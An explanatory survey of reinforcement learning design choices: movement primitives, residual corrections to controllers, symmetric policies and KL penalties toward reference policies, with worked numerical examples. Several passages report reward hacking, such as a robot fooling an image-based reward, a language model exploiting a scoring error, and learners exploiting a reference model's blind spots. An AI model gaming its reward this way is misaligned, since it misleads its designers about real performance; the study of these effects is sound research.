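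If the designer cares only about the box's final position, the step-by-step reward encourages unnecessary speed. Suppose the box starts half a metre from its goal and moves at a constant speed, and the learner receives a penalty equal to the remaining distance at every step. The penalties add up to about 5 if the box arrives in 20 steps and about 25 if it arrives in 100, although it ends up in the same place. The experiments show the effect on energy use. With rewards for precision only at the end, the whole-movement learner was about as precise as PPO with step-by-step rewards, but used roughly a tenth of the energy in box pushing and a hundredth in a reaching task.

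A jumping task produced a similar distortion. The step-by-step learners received a reward for height at every step and jumped several times per attempt. The whole-movement learner, rewarded for its greatest height, gathered energy for a single jump and went about 20 centimetres higher.

These advantages were smaller on tasks with several stages. When Otto and colleagues gave a reward only at the last step in 50 manipulation tasks, their method solved half of the tasks every time, but it did poorly on those with intermediate goals, such as picking up an object and placing it somewhere. They suggest using several primitives in sequence and rewarding each stage, which would bring back some of the reward shaping. Their method also needed two to three times as much data as step-by-step learning when frequent rewards were available. In table tennis, it returned the ball accurately only when it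 could also adjust the stroke's start time and speed, so the designers had to know that timing mattered and include it among the parameters.

### Committing or reacting

The whole-movement learner fixes its plan at the start, so it can't respond if the goal moves. Bahl, Mukadam and colleagues had already tried a compromise in *Neural Dynamic Policies for End-to-End Sensorimotor Learning* (2020). Their network takes observations of the scene and outputs a goal and weights for a dynamic movement primitive, then replaces them after a short time. They compared it with an ordinary network of about the same size on imitation tasks.

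| Task | Ordinary network, success (%) | With movement primitives, success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Throwing a cube into a bin | 53 | 64 |
| Picking up a cube | 67 | 41 |
| Pushing | 0 | 21 |
| Soccer | 89 | 89 |
| Opening a tap | 53 | 79 |

The primitives improved performance in three tasks and clearly hurt it in picking. In reinforcement learning, the network produced a new primitive after every five actions, because using each primitive for longer made the reward too sparse for the underlying algorithm. With only three actions per primitive, performance was much worse.

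Replacing the primitive so often loses much of its benefit. The primitive is guaranteed to reach its goal only if the goal and weights stay the same, and five actions are rarely enough to get there. The learner also goes back to exploring with separate actions, so it loses its advantage when rewards come late. When Otto and colleagues tested this method on a five-joint reaching task, it failed with both frequent and final rewards. Their results differ from the original ones partly because Bahl and colleagues counted only the states that the network observed, whereas Otto and colleagues counted every interaction with the environment.

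*TOP-ERL* still commits to a whole movement but aims to learn more from each attempt. It cuts the recorded movement into segments and trains a Transformer, the type of network behind language models, to estimate the value of each segment. This lets it reuse old attempts and learn from rewards received during the movement. In a box-pushing task with frequent rewards, it reached 80% success after 10 million interactions, while the next best method reached 60% after 50 million. With sparse rewards, it reached 70% after 14 million, while the next best methods again needed 50 million to reach 60%. One of those methods was the approach from *Open the Black Box* (Li and colleagues, 2024), which also learns whole movements but can't reuse old data in this way.

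The other chose an action at every step, but its random variations depended on the state and so were smoother than independent noise. Smooth experimentation therefore seems to explain part of the benefit of primitives. The type of command may explain another part. In box pushing, the whole-movement learners sent their plans to PD controllers, while the step-by-step learners commanded torques, which are often harder to learn with.

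The segment estimates in *TOP-ERL* depend heavily on varying the length of the segments at random during training. When Li, Tian and colleagues instead always cut the movement into 25 segments, success fell from 80% to 35% with frequent rewards and from 70% to 20% with sparse ones. The method still fixes its plan at the start of each attempt.

*Chunking the Critic* (2025), like *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning*, uses action sequences only to estimate values, and its policy chooses each action separately. It did better than standard step-by-step learners, especially on long tasks, even though it doesn't build a movement's form into the policy.

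### Rhythms that a policy adjusts

Walking has no final position, so a spring that settles at a goal is the wrong formula. Ijspeert and colleagues replace the fading clock with a phase φ that goes round in a circle, and the pushes then repeat. A trajectory generator is a similar device with fewer parameters. For example, it might move a foot forwards and backwards under a robot's body according to

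foot position = A sin φ + correction

The policy sets the amplitude A, the frequency F at which φ completes its circle, and the correction. If the feet don't slip, the robot's average speed is about 4AF. With A = 5 centimetres and F = 2 cycles per second, that is 0.4 metres per second. Raising A to 7.5 centimetres increases the speed to 0.6 metres per second without the policy having to relearn how to walk.

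Iscen, Caluwaerts and colleagues developed this arrangement in *Policies Modulating Trajectory Generators* (2018). The policy also observes the phase, which serves as a memory of where the robot is in its stride. This let a linear policy, which only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds them up, learn to make a four-legged robot walk at a chosen speed. The policy used only four measurements of the body's motion, learned in fewer than 1,000 attempts, and also worked on a real robot. Lee and colleagues used the same idea in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020) for a larger robot that walked through mud, snow and rubble without seeing the ground.

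Rana, Dasagi and colleagues (2020) object in *Multiplicative Controller Fusion* that a policy that only modifies a generator remains limited by it. In their method, a hand-written controller guides the early experiments, and its influence then fades out. The objection is stronger when the policy can make only small corrections. If it can shift the foot by at most 1 centimetre, it can't turn a 5-centimetre swing into a standstill without also reducing A. With no limit on its corrections, it can cancel the generator completely, because it receives the phase as an input. The generator then affects where the search starts but doesn't rule anything out.

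### Bodies with matching sides

A robot with identical left and right legs should respond to a push from the left with the mirror image of its response to a push from the right. If M swaps left and right, this requirement is

π(Ms) = Mπ(s)

A network that always satisfies it is called equivariant. One way to build such a policy is to take any network h and average its answer with the mirrored answer for the mirrored situation:

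π(s) = ½[h(s) + M h(Ms)]

Suppose that when the robot leans left, h commands 4 for the left leg and 1 for the right. When it leans right by the same amount, h commands 2 and 6. Swapping the second pair gives 6 and 2, and averaging that with the first pair gives 5 and 1.5. The combined policy commands 5 and 1.5 when the robot leans left, and 1.5 and 5 when it leans right, so anything it learns about leaning one way also applies to leaning the other way, with the legs swapped.

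Requiring a policy to be symmetric doesn't reduce the best performance it can achieve if the body, surroundings and reward are all symmetric and the policy can act randomly. The learner can take any best policy and choose between it and its mirror image with equal probability. Without randomness, the requirement can make a robot drive into an obstacle directly ahead, because it must steer by an amount that equals its own mirror image, and the only such amount is zero. If a motor on one side is worn, the robot needs a different response on each side, which the policy can't learn unless its inputs show which side is weak.

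Symmetry in the policy also differs from a reward for symmetric movement, which a robot could earn by standing still. The equivariant policy creates no such incentive, but it does not ensure an even gait, because a robot can limp on the left or the right depending on how it started.

In *Leveraging Symmetry in RL-based Legged Locomotion Control* (2024), Su, Huang and colleagues compared an equivariant network, an ordinary network, and an ordinary network that also trained on mirrored copies of its experience. The tasks included walking on two legs and pushing doors. In simulation, the equivariant network learned from the least data and performed best. Both symmetric methods produced better gaits than the ordinary network and worked on real robots without further training.

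### A planner inside the policy

A designer who knows how a machine moves can build that knowledge into the policy as a model for planning. In model predictive control, a planner uses the model to compare possible sequences of actions over a short period, carries out the first action of the best sequence, and then plans again. Learning can supply what the planner lacks. Rana and colleagues describe a navigation system by Bansal and colleagues that works without a map because a trained network chooses obstacle-free points for it to move to. A conventional controller plans the path to those points, so the network doesn't have to learn how to drive.

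The learner can also adjust what the planner tries to achieve. Take a cart at position p that moves by u when the planner chooses a push of u. The planner minimises

a(p + u − target)² + bu²

where a and b are positive weights on missing the target and on effort. The best push is

u = a(target − p)/(a + b)

With the cart 1 metre from the target and a = b = 1, the push is 0.5. If the learner raises a to 4, the push becomes 0.8. Because this formula is smooth, a training algorithm can calculate how a small change in a would affect the reward and adjust the network that produced a. *Differentiable MPC for End-to-end Planning and Control* (Amos et al., 2018) shows how to do this for longer plans.

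If the model is right, no positive values of a and b can make this cart overshoot, because the push is always less than the remaining distance. But a learner that can also move the target can produce any push. To get a push of 1.5 with a = b = 1, it sets the target 3 metres away. The planner's target then becomes an indirect way to command a force, just as a joint's target angle can be an indirect way to command a torque.

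An incorrect model causes errors that learning can only partly repair. If the cart is on ice and moves twice as far as predicted, the learner can reduce a to get the right push. If the model omits a wall, changing a and b won't take the cart around it, so the learner has to find targets that do. In *Actor-Critic Model Predictive Control* (2024), Romero, Song and Scaramuzza trained a network to set the costs for a planner that flew a small drone. The drone learned demanding manoeuvres by trial and error, and it coped better with conditions outside its training than a drone controlled by an ordinary network.

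## What does learning add on top of a hand-built controller?

Engineers can reuse what they know about controlling a machine by putting a planner inside the policy, but it is simpler to leave an existing controller as it is and let a learner add to its output. Many factory controllers follow a path accurately but fail when parts touch, because contact and friction are hard to model. Residual reinforcement learning trains a correction for what such a controller gets wrong, and the robot executes the sum of the two outputs.

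### How the correction learns

Johannink, Bahl and colleagues (2018), in *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control*, give the following procedure for each time step:

1. The learner observes the state and chooses a correction, with some random noise so that it tries new things.
2. The base controller computes its own output, and the robot executes the sum.
3. The learner records the state, the correction and the result.
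4. The learner draws a sample of past records and updates its policy with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

The learner records only its correction, not the sum, so it treats the base controller as part of the environment, like the motors. Silver, Allen and colleagues (2018), in *Residual Policy Learning*, developed the same idea in parallel and wrote it as a new decision problem. If P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that command a leads from state s to state s′, a correction a has the effect

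P′(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, base(s) + a)

The algorithm never needs to look inside the base controller, which can be a formula, a planner or a list of if-then rules.

Silver and colleagues also made the correction start at zero by setting the weights in the last layer of its network to zero. Even with a perfect controller, performance could then get worse, because the value estimates used to train the correction start out wrong. So they trained the value estimates alone for a while before letting the policy change. Performance still dipped early in training but soon recovered.

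### Inserting a block

Johannink and colleagues tested the method on a real robot arm that had to lower a block into the gap between two standing blocks without knocking them over. Their hand-written controller moved the gripper to the goal from above. The table shows how many of 20 attempts succeeded.

| Standing blocks | Controller alone | Controller plus correction |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 20 | 20 |
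| Some tilted by 20 degrees | 2 | 15 |

Learning took about 8,000 time steps, or roughly three hours. The robot learned to nudge the tilted blocks into place on the way down, which is hard to program by hand. Learning without the hand-built controller was slower, and the robot performed worse in the end.

The controller used only the robot's own position, whereas the learned correction also received the positions of the blocks from a camera system. Some of the improvement over the controller alone may therefore come from this extra information, and an engineer could have written a controller that used it too.

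The base controller also did not free the designers from shaping the reward. In simulation, the reward at each step was

−(distance to the goal) − λ × (tilt of the left block + tilt of the right block)

and on the real robot they added penalties for shifting or twisting the blocks, each with its own weight. The penalties for disturbing the blocks partly describe the goal, since an attempt succeeded only if the blocks stayed upright and ended in the right place. The distance term is guidance, even though the controller was already bringing the gripper to the goal.

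### Plugs and simpler rewards

A later study by an overlapping team tested whether a base controller makes such guidance unnecessary. Schoettler, Nair and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion Tasks with Visual Inputs*, had a real arm insert three kinds of electrical plug. They compared three rewards:

- **Electrical signal:** 1 if the plug makes a working connection, and 0 otherwise. They could measure this only for the USB plug.
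- **Goal image:** minus the difference between the current camera image and a picture of the inserted plug.
- **Shaped:** a formula with terms for the distance to the socket and the force on the gripper.

The base controller was proportional, so it moved the hand by a fixed fraction of the remaining distance at each step. The fraction was 1 in the two horizontal directions and 0.3 vertically. The table gives success rates over 25 attempts, first with the exact target position and then with the target shifted by 1 millimetre. The results for the electrical signal and the goal image both come from the learning algorithm SAC.

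| Plug and reward | Controller alone (%) | Learning alone (%) | Controller plus correction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| USB, electrical signal | 100 / 60 | 16 / 8 | 88 / 84 |
| USB, goal image | 100 / 60 | 36 / 32 | 100 / 80 |
| USB, shaped | 100 / 60 | 28 / 20 | 100 / 84 |
| Model-E, goal image | 52 / 24 | 0 / 0 | 100 / 76 |
| Model-E, shaped | 52 / 24 | 0 / 0 | 100 / 76 |

When given the exact target, the controller alone always inserted the USB plug, so learning had nothing to add. Learning helped when the target was wrong or the plug was difficult, as with the Model-E, which has several edges to align and needs a strong push. With the base controller in place, the simpler rewards worked about as well as the shaped one. But with TD3, a different learning algorithm, the corrected controller never inserted the USB plug when the reward came from the goal image.

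The designers still used the socket's location, but moved it from the shaped reward, which measured the distance to the socket, to the base controller, which steered towards it. If that location is wrong, a distance reward is highest when the robot holds the plug in the wrong place. A controller with the wrong target also starts the robot in the wrong place, but the reward from the electrical signal still depends on making a connection.

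The controller also prevented one form of reward hacking. Without it, the robot learning from goal images sometimes moved the plug down in front of or behind the socket, which made the image look more like the goal. The robot did not do this when the controller held its hand in line with the socket.

### How far can a correction reach?

Suppose the hole is at position 0 and the controller's target is 2 millimetres to the right of it. With gain k and correction c, the hand at position x moves at each step by

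k(2 − x) + c

It comes to rest where this is zero, at

x = 2 + c/k

Without a correction, the hand stops 2 millimetres from the hole. At gain 1, a correction of −2 cancels the error, but if the designer limits corrections to 1 millimetre in either direction, the hand can get no closer than 1 millimetre. At gain 0.3, a correction of −0.6 would be enough, because the controller pulls back less strongly. In general, the correction can move the resting point by up to the limit divided by the gain.

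The limit also determines how safely the robot can experiment. At gain 1, a robot that tries random corrections of up to 1 millimetre stays within 1 millimetre of the controller's target once it arrives. With a limit of 10 millimetres, it may hit whatever is next to the socket.

A larger limit also makes the hole harder to find. Suppose the plug goes in if it is within half a millimetre of the hole in both horizontal directions, and the learner is equally likely to try any permitted pair of corrections.

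| Limit in each direction | Chance of hitting the hole per try |
|---|---|
| 1 mm | 0 |
| 3 mm | 1 in 36 |
| 10 mm | 1 in 400 |

The best limit is slightly larger than the controller's error, which the designer usually doesn't know. If the limit is too small and only success is rewarded, every attempt gets zero reward and, as with a mistaken ban, the designer can't tell why from the training record. The designer can widen the limit in stages, but this takes more training.

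The learned correction also has to stay, because the controller pulls the hand towards the wrong target at every step. Johannink and colleagues found in simulation that learning could compensate for a constant bias in the commands, and performance barely changed as they increased the bias. But the mistake remains in the controller, and the robot now depends on both the controller and the correction that offsets its mistake.

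### Better experience or an easier problem?

A base controller could help simply by taking the robot to useful places during training. To test this, Silver and colleagues built a comparison learner that trained a complete policy but let the controller choose some of the actions. This learner got experience from the controller without adding the controller's output to its own.

The experiments used six simulated tasks. In five of them, the learner received a reward of 1 when an object was close to its target and no reward otherwise. All the learners in those five tasks also reused failed attempts by treating the place where the object ended up as the goal, so the controller was not their only help with sparse rewards.

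When the robot had to push a cube across a table, the comparison learner did almost as well as the one that learned a correction, so most of the benefit came from better experience. The correction helped more when the robot had to pick up a hook and drag a cube with it, using noisy measurements of where both objects were. The controller succeeded about 15% of the time, and the learned correction raised this to about 80%. Learning from scratch failed, and the comparison learner had barely begun to succeed after 5 million steps. Adjusting a movement that almost works seems easier than learning the whole movement, even from good examples.

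Learned corrections also compensated for a controller whose gains were too high, which made it overshoot and place a cube correctly only half the time. With a correction, the robot placed the cube correctly 100% of the time after about a million training steps, roughly a tenth of what learning from scratch needed.

### When the controller gets in the way

Rana, Dasagi and colleagues (2021) object in *Bayesian Controller Fusion* that the early studies made only small changes to their controllers and did not explore very poor ones. As with a trajectory generator, a learner with unlimited corrections can in principle cancel the controller, but this may be hard to learn. For example, if the controller turns sharply whenever an obstacle comes within a metre, a correction that cancels the turn has to start at exactly the same distance.

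Their method combines the two outputs according to how certain each one is. They train ten copies of the policy and measure how much their actions vary, which gives the policy a spread σ₁. The controller gets a spread σ₂, mostly set by the designer. If the policy's preferred action is m₁ and the controller's is m₂, the combined action is centred on

(m₁σ₂² + m₂σ₁²) / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

Suppose the policy favours a turn of 1, the controller favours 0, and σ₂ is 0.5. Early in training, σ₁ might be 1, so the robot turns by 0.2. Once the copies agree better and σ₁ has fallen to 0.25, it turns by 0.8. If the robot enters an unfamiliar area, the copies disagree again and the controller regains most of its influence.

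Rana and colleagues compared this with residual learning on two simulated tasks. In navigation, the final policy improved on the controller's return by 116%, against 95% for residual learning. The gap was much larger in a reaching task, at 282% against 110%. There the robot got a higher return by keeping its arm in poses from which it could easily move in any direction, but the controller moved the hand straight to the goal without accounting for this. Residual learning still more than doubled the controller's return, so the poor controller reduced its benefit but didn't eliminate it.

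The designer has to choose σ₂, much like the limit on a correction. When σ₂ was too small, the controller dominated and the policy failed to learn from its own actions. Learning also failed when σ₂ was above 1, because the controller had too little influence to guide exploration. Replacing the controller with random actions gave no benefit, but a simple controller that drove straight at the goal and ignored obstacles still helped the robot learn to do better. That controller would be a poor choice for a real robot, which would hit the obstacles while learning.

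Another remedy is to phase out the controller gradually, as Rana and colleagues did in 2020. When they left out this step, the policy soon settled at about the controller's level of performance. On a real robot, they brought the controller back as a fallback where the policy was uncertain. The policy alone collided with something on both test routes. The combination completed both, taking 184 seconds on the first, compared with 271 for the controller alone.

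Combining the outputs of the controller and the policy can fail when both are confident and they disagree. If the controller steers left around a pillar and the policy steers right, averaging their outputs sends the robot straight into the pillar. Rana and colleagues suggest using the controller alone when the two disagree completely, which keeps the robot safe only if the controller is right.

### Correcting a policy that copies people

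A hand-written controller usually needs to know where objects are, and someone has to write a new one for each task. *Residual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (Alakuijala, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, 2021) replaced the hand-written controller with a policy cloned from demonstrations, which works from camera images. This policy was frozen, and a correction to its actions was trained with a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. The correction took the cloned policy's action and the visual features that policy had learned to extract as inputs.

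On seven simulated tasks, training started from cloned policies that succeeded between about 30% and 90% of the time. Success rates fell only slightly, if at all, when training began. The designers no longer had to write a controller, but they still had to decide how large the corrections could be. They tried five scale factors from 0.01 to 1 and five amounts of random variation, and kept the best combination.

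The learner can also choose between two actions instead of adding them together. In *Imitation Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a cloned policy and a learned policy each propose an action, and the robot takes the one with the higher estimated value. When the cloned policy was much worse, performance started lower but ended about as high, because the robot can ignore a bad action instead of having to add a correction that cancels it.

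*Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies* (Ankile, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) extends the additive method to a real humanoid robot with two five-fingered hands. ResFiT, the paper's method, starts from a frozen policy that produces chunks of actions. Each chunk contains 870 numbers, too many for reinforcement learning to adjust easily, so ResFiT learns a correction to only the 29 joint commands at each time step. The robot keeps the long plan but can react while carrying it out.

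The robot had trouble picking up a small woolly ball because its hand hovered over the ball or missed it. After 134 practice attempts, its success rate at placing the ball in a box rose from 14% to 64%. The only reward was a 1 when a person marked an attempt as successful. In simulation, policies trained without a frozen base learned to move faster and more aggressively, in ways that Ankile and colleagues considered unsuitable for a real robot. However, a policy that corrects a frozen base stays close to it and can't discover a fundamentally different strategy.

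A person can also help during practice. In *HiL-ResRL* (Liu, Mai and colleagues, 2026), an operator watches the robot and steers it with a hand-held device when it goes wrong. The learner then trains on these interventions as well as its own attempts. In one hour of practice at inserting a multi-pin plug, the robot triggered 2 emergency stops with an operator and 15 without one. Force sensing also helped, since the gripper hid the socket from the cameras. The success rate was 93% when the learned correction could use force measurements and 50% when it couldn't.

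*Residual Compliant Policy* (Jiang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses learned corrections for tasks that require a gentle touch, such as tipping a box upright against a wall. The robot's underlying controller makes the hand behave like a spring, much as impedance control does. The cloned policy chooses the target pose and one of two stiffness levels, and the correction can shift only the target's position. The team collected seven human demonstrations, generated more in simulation, and trained the correction entirely in simulation.

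| Study | Task | Base alone | With correction | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ankile and colleagues | Put a woolly ball in a box | 14% | 64% | 15 minutes on the robot |
| Ankile and colleagues | Pass a package from hand to hand and put it in a box | 23% | 64% | 76 minutes on the robot |
| Liu and colleagues | Place a plug, stand it upright, or insert it | 50–80% | Over 90% | 40–90 minutes on the robot |
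| Jiang and colleagues | Flip objects under unfamiliar conditions | 35 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 1,000 rounds of training in simulation |

The practice times leave out much of the human work. Ankile and colleagues used about 900 to 1,000 demonstrations for each base policy, and people had to reset the scene and judge each attempt. The last result is also less certain than the others. If the two policies were equally reliable, all five failures would come from the same policy about 5% of the time. Under familiar conditions, the base policy alone succeeded in 89 of 90 trials.

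Liu and colleagues, like Ankile and colleagues, rewarded only success. Jiang and colleagues also penalised excessive force and large or abrupt corrections, and they counted an attempt as a failure if the robot slid an object that it should have flipped. They evidently didn't rely on the base policy to rule out sliding.

The penalty for large corrections acts as a soft limit, and its effect depends on the rest of the reward. For the hand that is 2 millimetres off at gain 1, if the reward were minus the squared error minus 0.25 times the squared correction, the best correction would be 1.6 millimetres, leaving the hand 0.4 millimetres from the hole. If a bonus for inserting the plug replaced the squared-error term, the learner would have a reason to make whatever correction is needed to insert it, as long as the bonus exceeded the penalty.

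## What happens when a learner is kept close to a reference policy?

A penalty on large corrections keeps a robot near its base controller. Designers of game-playing programs and language models apply the same idea to a whole policy. They choose a reference policy, usually one that copies people, and train a network with a penalty for moving away from it. The solution knowledge then comes from recordings of people, so designers don't have to write down how to chop a tree or phrase an apology.

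### Three ways to use demonstrations

The simplest way to use a reference policy is to clone one from demonstrations and start trial-and-error learning from it, in line with Sutton and Barto's advice. The learner can then correct the demonstrators' mistakes, but it can also lose their skills.

The designer can also keep the recordings in the training data, so that every update draws partly on them. Nair, McGrew and colleagues did this in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2018). Their robot copied a recorded action only where it estimated that action to be better than its current choice, so it could ignore poor demonstrations once it had learned better actions.

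A KL penalty measures how far the learner has moved and subtracts a cost for it. If π(y) is the probability that the learner chooses y, and π₀(y) is the reference policy's probability, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is

KL(π‖π₀) = sum over all y of π(y) ln[π(y)/π₀(y)]

The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical. If the reference takes each of two actions half the time, a learner that takes the first one 90% of the time has a divergence of 0.37 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural), and one that always takes it has a divergence of 0.69. A learner that always takes an action the reference takes 1% of the time has a divergence of 4.6.

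### Learning Minecraft from videos

*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) tested the penalty in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft tools. The agent acted 20 times a second through the ordinary mouse and keyboard controls. Collecting one log takes 60 attack actions in a row. A player who pressed the attack button at random half the time would manage this about once in 10¹⁸ tries.

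The team first trained a network to copy about 70,000 hours of online video. They then trained one version further on videos of people starting a new game. The reinforcement learning task was to make a diamond pickaxe within 10 minutes, with rewards for the items needed along the way.

| Starting policy | KL penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random | No | Almost no reward |
| Copies general videos | Yes | Reached iron ore and furnaces, but never smelted iron |
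| Copies early-game videos | Yes | Made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of games |
| Copies early-game videos | No | Got no further than crafting tables |

The last two rows differ mainly in the penalty. Baker and colleagues suggest that the agent without it forgot later skills while it was learning to collect wood. For example, the videos had shown it how to use a furnace, but it could earn no reward for using one until it had wood, stone and ore. The penalty may also have helped by steadying the updates. Without it, the agent needed a lower learning rate, and the researchers chose the best of five.

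Baker and colleagues used KL(π₀‖π), which suited this purpose because it averages over the reference policy's choices instead of the learner's. If the learner completely drops an action that the reference takes 1% of the time, KL(π₀‖π) is infinite, whereas KL(π‖π₀), the version usually used for language models, is only 0.01 nats. The Minecraft penalty therefore protects rare skills, while the language-model penalty mainly discourages the learner from doing things that the reference would not.

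The researchers also weakened the penalty a little after every round of training, and by the end it had about a seventh of its original strength. They wanted to let the agent depart from human behaviour once it had found the rewards.

The designers used reward shaping as well as demonstrations. They listed 15 types of item and set a reward and usually a maximum quantity for each. These rewards could mislead the agent. For example, the fastest way to earn the cobblestone reward is to dig straight down and leave the crafting table behind, but the agent needs that table to make its next tool.

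### Playing Diplomacy with people

Copying people was a way to find the rewards in Minecraft, but in Diplomacy, understanding how people play is part of the task. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete to control a map of Europe. Players usually need each other's help, and in the version without negotiation they can signal only through their moves. A program that has played only against copies of itself may use conventions that nobody else understands.

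Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, trained a program called Diplodocus with the objective

expected score − λ × KL(policy‖human policy)

where a network trained on human games supplies the human policy. When the program plans, it assumes that the other players have various values of λ, some of which keep them close to human habits. It uses a low value for its own moves. The penalty therefore serves mostly to predict the other players, and the program can depart from human play when that pays.

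In games against a mixed group of programs, two versions of Diplodocus, which was penalised for departing from human play, scored 28% and 29%, where an equal share would be 14.3%. A program that started from cloned human play but was then trained without the penalty scored 15%, and one that used no human data scored 13%. Both unpenalised programs became worse at predicting human moves as training went on, so starting from human play was not enough to keep play human-like. They also used a different planning algorithm, so the penalty may not explain the whole gap in scores.

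The team then ran 200 games, each with one program and six people. The two versions of Diplodocus averaged scores of 27% and 26%, the highest of all players with more than two games. The margins of error were about 4 points, too wide to prove that Diplodocus was better than the strongest people. Three expert players who judged anonymised games all chose a version of Diplodocus as the player they would most like to cooperate with.

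### Where the penalty leads

For a language model, the choice y is a whole answer and r(y) is its score. The learner maximises

sum of π(y) r(y) − β × sum of π(y) ln[π(y)/π₀(y)]

where β (beta) is the price of moving away from the reference. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy for this objective. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total, so the benefit of extra probability must be the same for every answer:

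r(y) − β ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] − β = constant

Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each answer's reference probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score.

Suppose there are three possible answers to a question. The reference policy gives a plain answer 70% of the time, a better answer 29% of the time and a worthless answer 1% of the time. The scores should be 0, 1 and 0, but an error in the scoring gives the worthless answer 5. At β = 1, the three weights are

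- 0.70 × e⁰ = 0.70
- 0.29 × e¹ = 0.79
- 0.01 × e⁵ = 1.48

These add up to 2.97, so the worthless answer now appears about 50% of the time. The table gives the results for several values of β.

| Answer | Reference (%) | β = 5 (%) | β = 2 (%) | β = 1 (%) | β = 0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, scored 0 | 70 | 64.7 | 53.8 | 23.5 | 0.3 |
| Better, scored 1 | 29 | 32.8 | 36.8 | 26.5 | 1.0 |
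| Worthless, wrongly scored 5 | 1 | 2.5 | 9.4 | 49.9 | 98.7 |

Only the better answer has true value, so its share is also the true reward. As β decreases, this share rises from 29% to a peak of 37% at a β of about 1.75, then falls. At β = 1, the learner is worse than the policy it started from, although its average score has risen from 0.34 to 2.76. A designer who doesn't know about the error can't find the peak from the scores.

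The penalty also limits how much the learner improves when the scoring is correct. If the worthless answer scored 0, as it should, a learner at β = 1 would give the better answer only 53% of the time.

If the reference policy gives an answer zero probability, the learner does too, whatever the answer's score, just as if the designer had banned it. Language models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, so in practice a high enough score can overcome a low reference probability. An answer that the reference gives once in a million times must score about 14β higher than one it gives almost always to become equally likely.

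### A prior and some evidence

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets this formula as a Bayesian update. A Bayesian update multiplies each prior probability by the strength of the evidence for it, then rescales the results to get posterior probabilities. Here the reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the trained policy is the posterior. With a small β, the scores count as strong evidence.

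This interpretation explains why a designer might want the penalty even if the scores were perfect. A learner that only maximises its score puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, so a model trained this way to write stories would always write the same one, which is not much use. With the penalty, the learner keeps some of the reference policy's variety.

Treating the target as a posterior also separates choosing the target from reaching it. Reinforcement learning is one way to approximate the posterior, but a program could also draw many answers from the reference policy and discard some according to their scores. If the only requirement is that the model never swears, the target is the reference policy with every text containing a swear word removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled. This feasible-set restriction leaves the relative probabilities of the permitted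 texts unchanged.

### A mixed channel

Korbak and colleagues also show that the penalty can be written as part of the reward. The learner in effect maximises the average of

r(y) + β ln π₀(y) − β ln π(y)

The second term is a fixed bonus for doing what the reference policy does. In the example at β = 1, it gives the plain answer 4.25 points more than the worthless one, which nearly cancels the scoring error. The third term rewards variety and changes as the learner changes. Together the two terms act as a shaped reward. Unlike potential-based rewards, they don't cancel out, so the best policy under the penalised objective generally differs from the best policy for the task.

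A KL penalty changes the scoring, as a bonus does, but the knowledge it adds comes from a reference policy rather than a formula the designer wrote. This makes some mistakes less likely. For example, a robot given a bonus for recharging may sit on its charger. Rewarding it for resembling a recorded working robot gives it no reason to do so unless the recorded robot did.

The designer's assumptions are now in the reference policy. In Minecraft, people press nothing in 35% of video frames. Early policies trained to imitate them often took no action more than 95% of the time, so Baker and colleagues removed idle frames from the data. They also trained further on early-game videos, which had a large effect, since the agent that had seen only the general collection never learned to smelt iron. Both decisions reflected beliefs about how to play the game, although neither was part of the reward.

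### A copy is not the person

A penalty also protects only against what the reference policy makes unlikely. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that designers trust people but penalise divergence from a model of people. Suppose a person would never take an action, but the model gives it a probability of 1% because the training data had too few examples to rule it out. A learner that takes the action 1% of the time has zero divergence from the model, even though its divergence from the person is infinite.

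The problem is worst in new situations, where a good predictor should be unsure. Cohen and colleagues proved a result about an ideal predictor that considers every possible program as an explanation of human behaviour, giving more weight to shorter ones. One such program behaves like a person until something happens that has never happened before, and then does whatever earns the most reward. It predicts all the recorded behaviour correctly, so the recordings provide no evidence against it. The penalty a learner incurs for adopting this behaviour therefore depends on the program's length, not on how safely the recorded people behaved.

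The proof limits the learner's total divergence over its lifetime, so a strict enough limit would still prevent the behaviour. More data helps very slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

Real language models are not ideal predictors, but when Cohen and colleagues tested Mixtral, an openly available model, they found that it also tended not to rule out simple behaviours. A learner penalised for moving away from Mixtral exploited this tendency, a result the researchers call bad but not catastrophic. They propose using a reference policy that asks a person for help when it is uncertain, but they had no practical way to build one for a large model.

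### Rare but enormous errors

In the three-answer example, a large enough β kept the damage small. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that a large β can fail to do this when scoring errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors become rare more slowly than any exponential curve falls. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people aim for it.

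The learner in the proof behaves exactly like the reference policy most of the time, but very occasionally gives an answer whose score is enormous and wrong. To raise its average score by 10, it could give answers scored at about 1,000 in 1% of cases, or answers scored at about a million in 0.001% of cases. The table compares the divergence when the reference policy produces a score of at least t with probability 1/t² (a heavy tail) and with probability e⁻ᵗ (a light tail).

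| Score of the mistaken answers | How often the learner gives them | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

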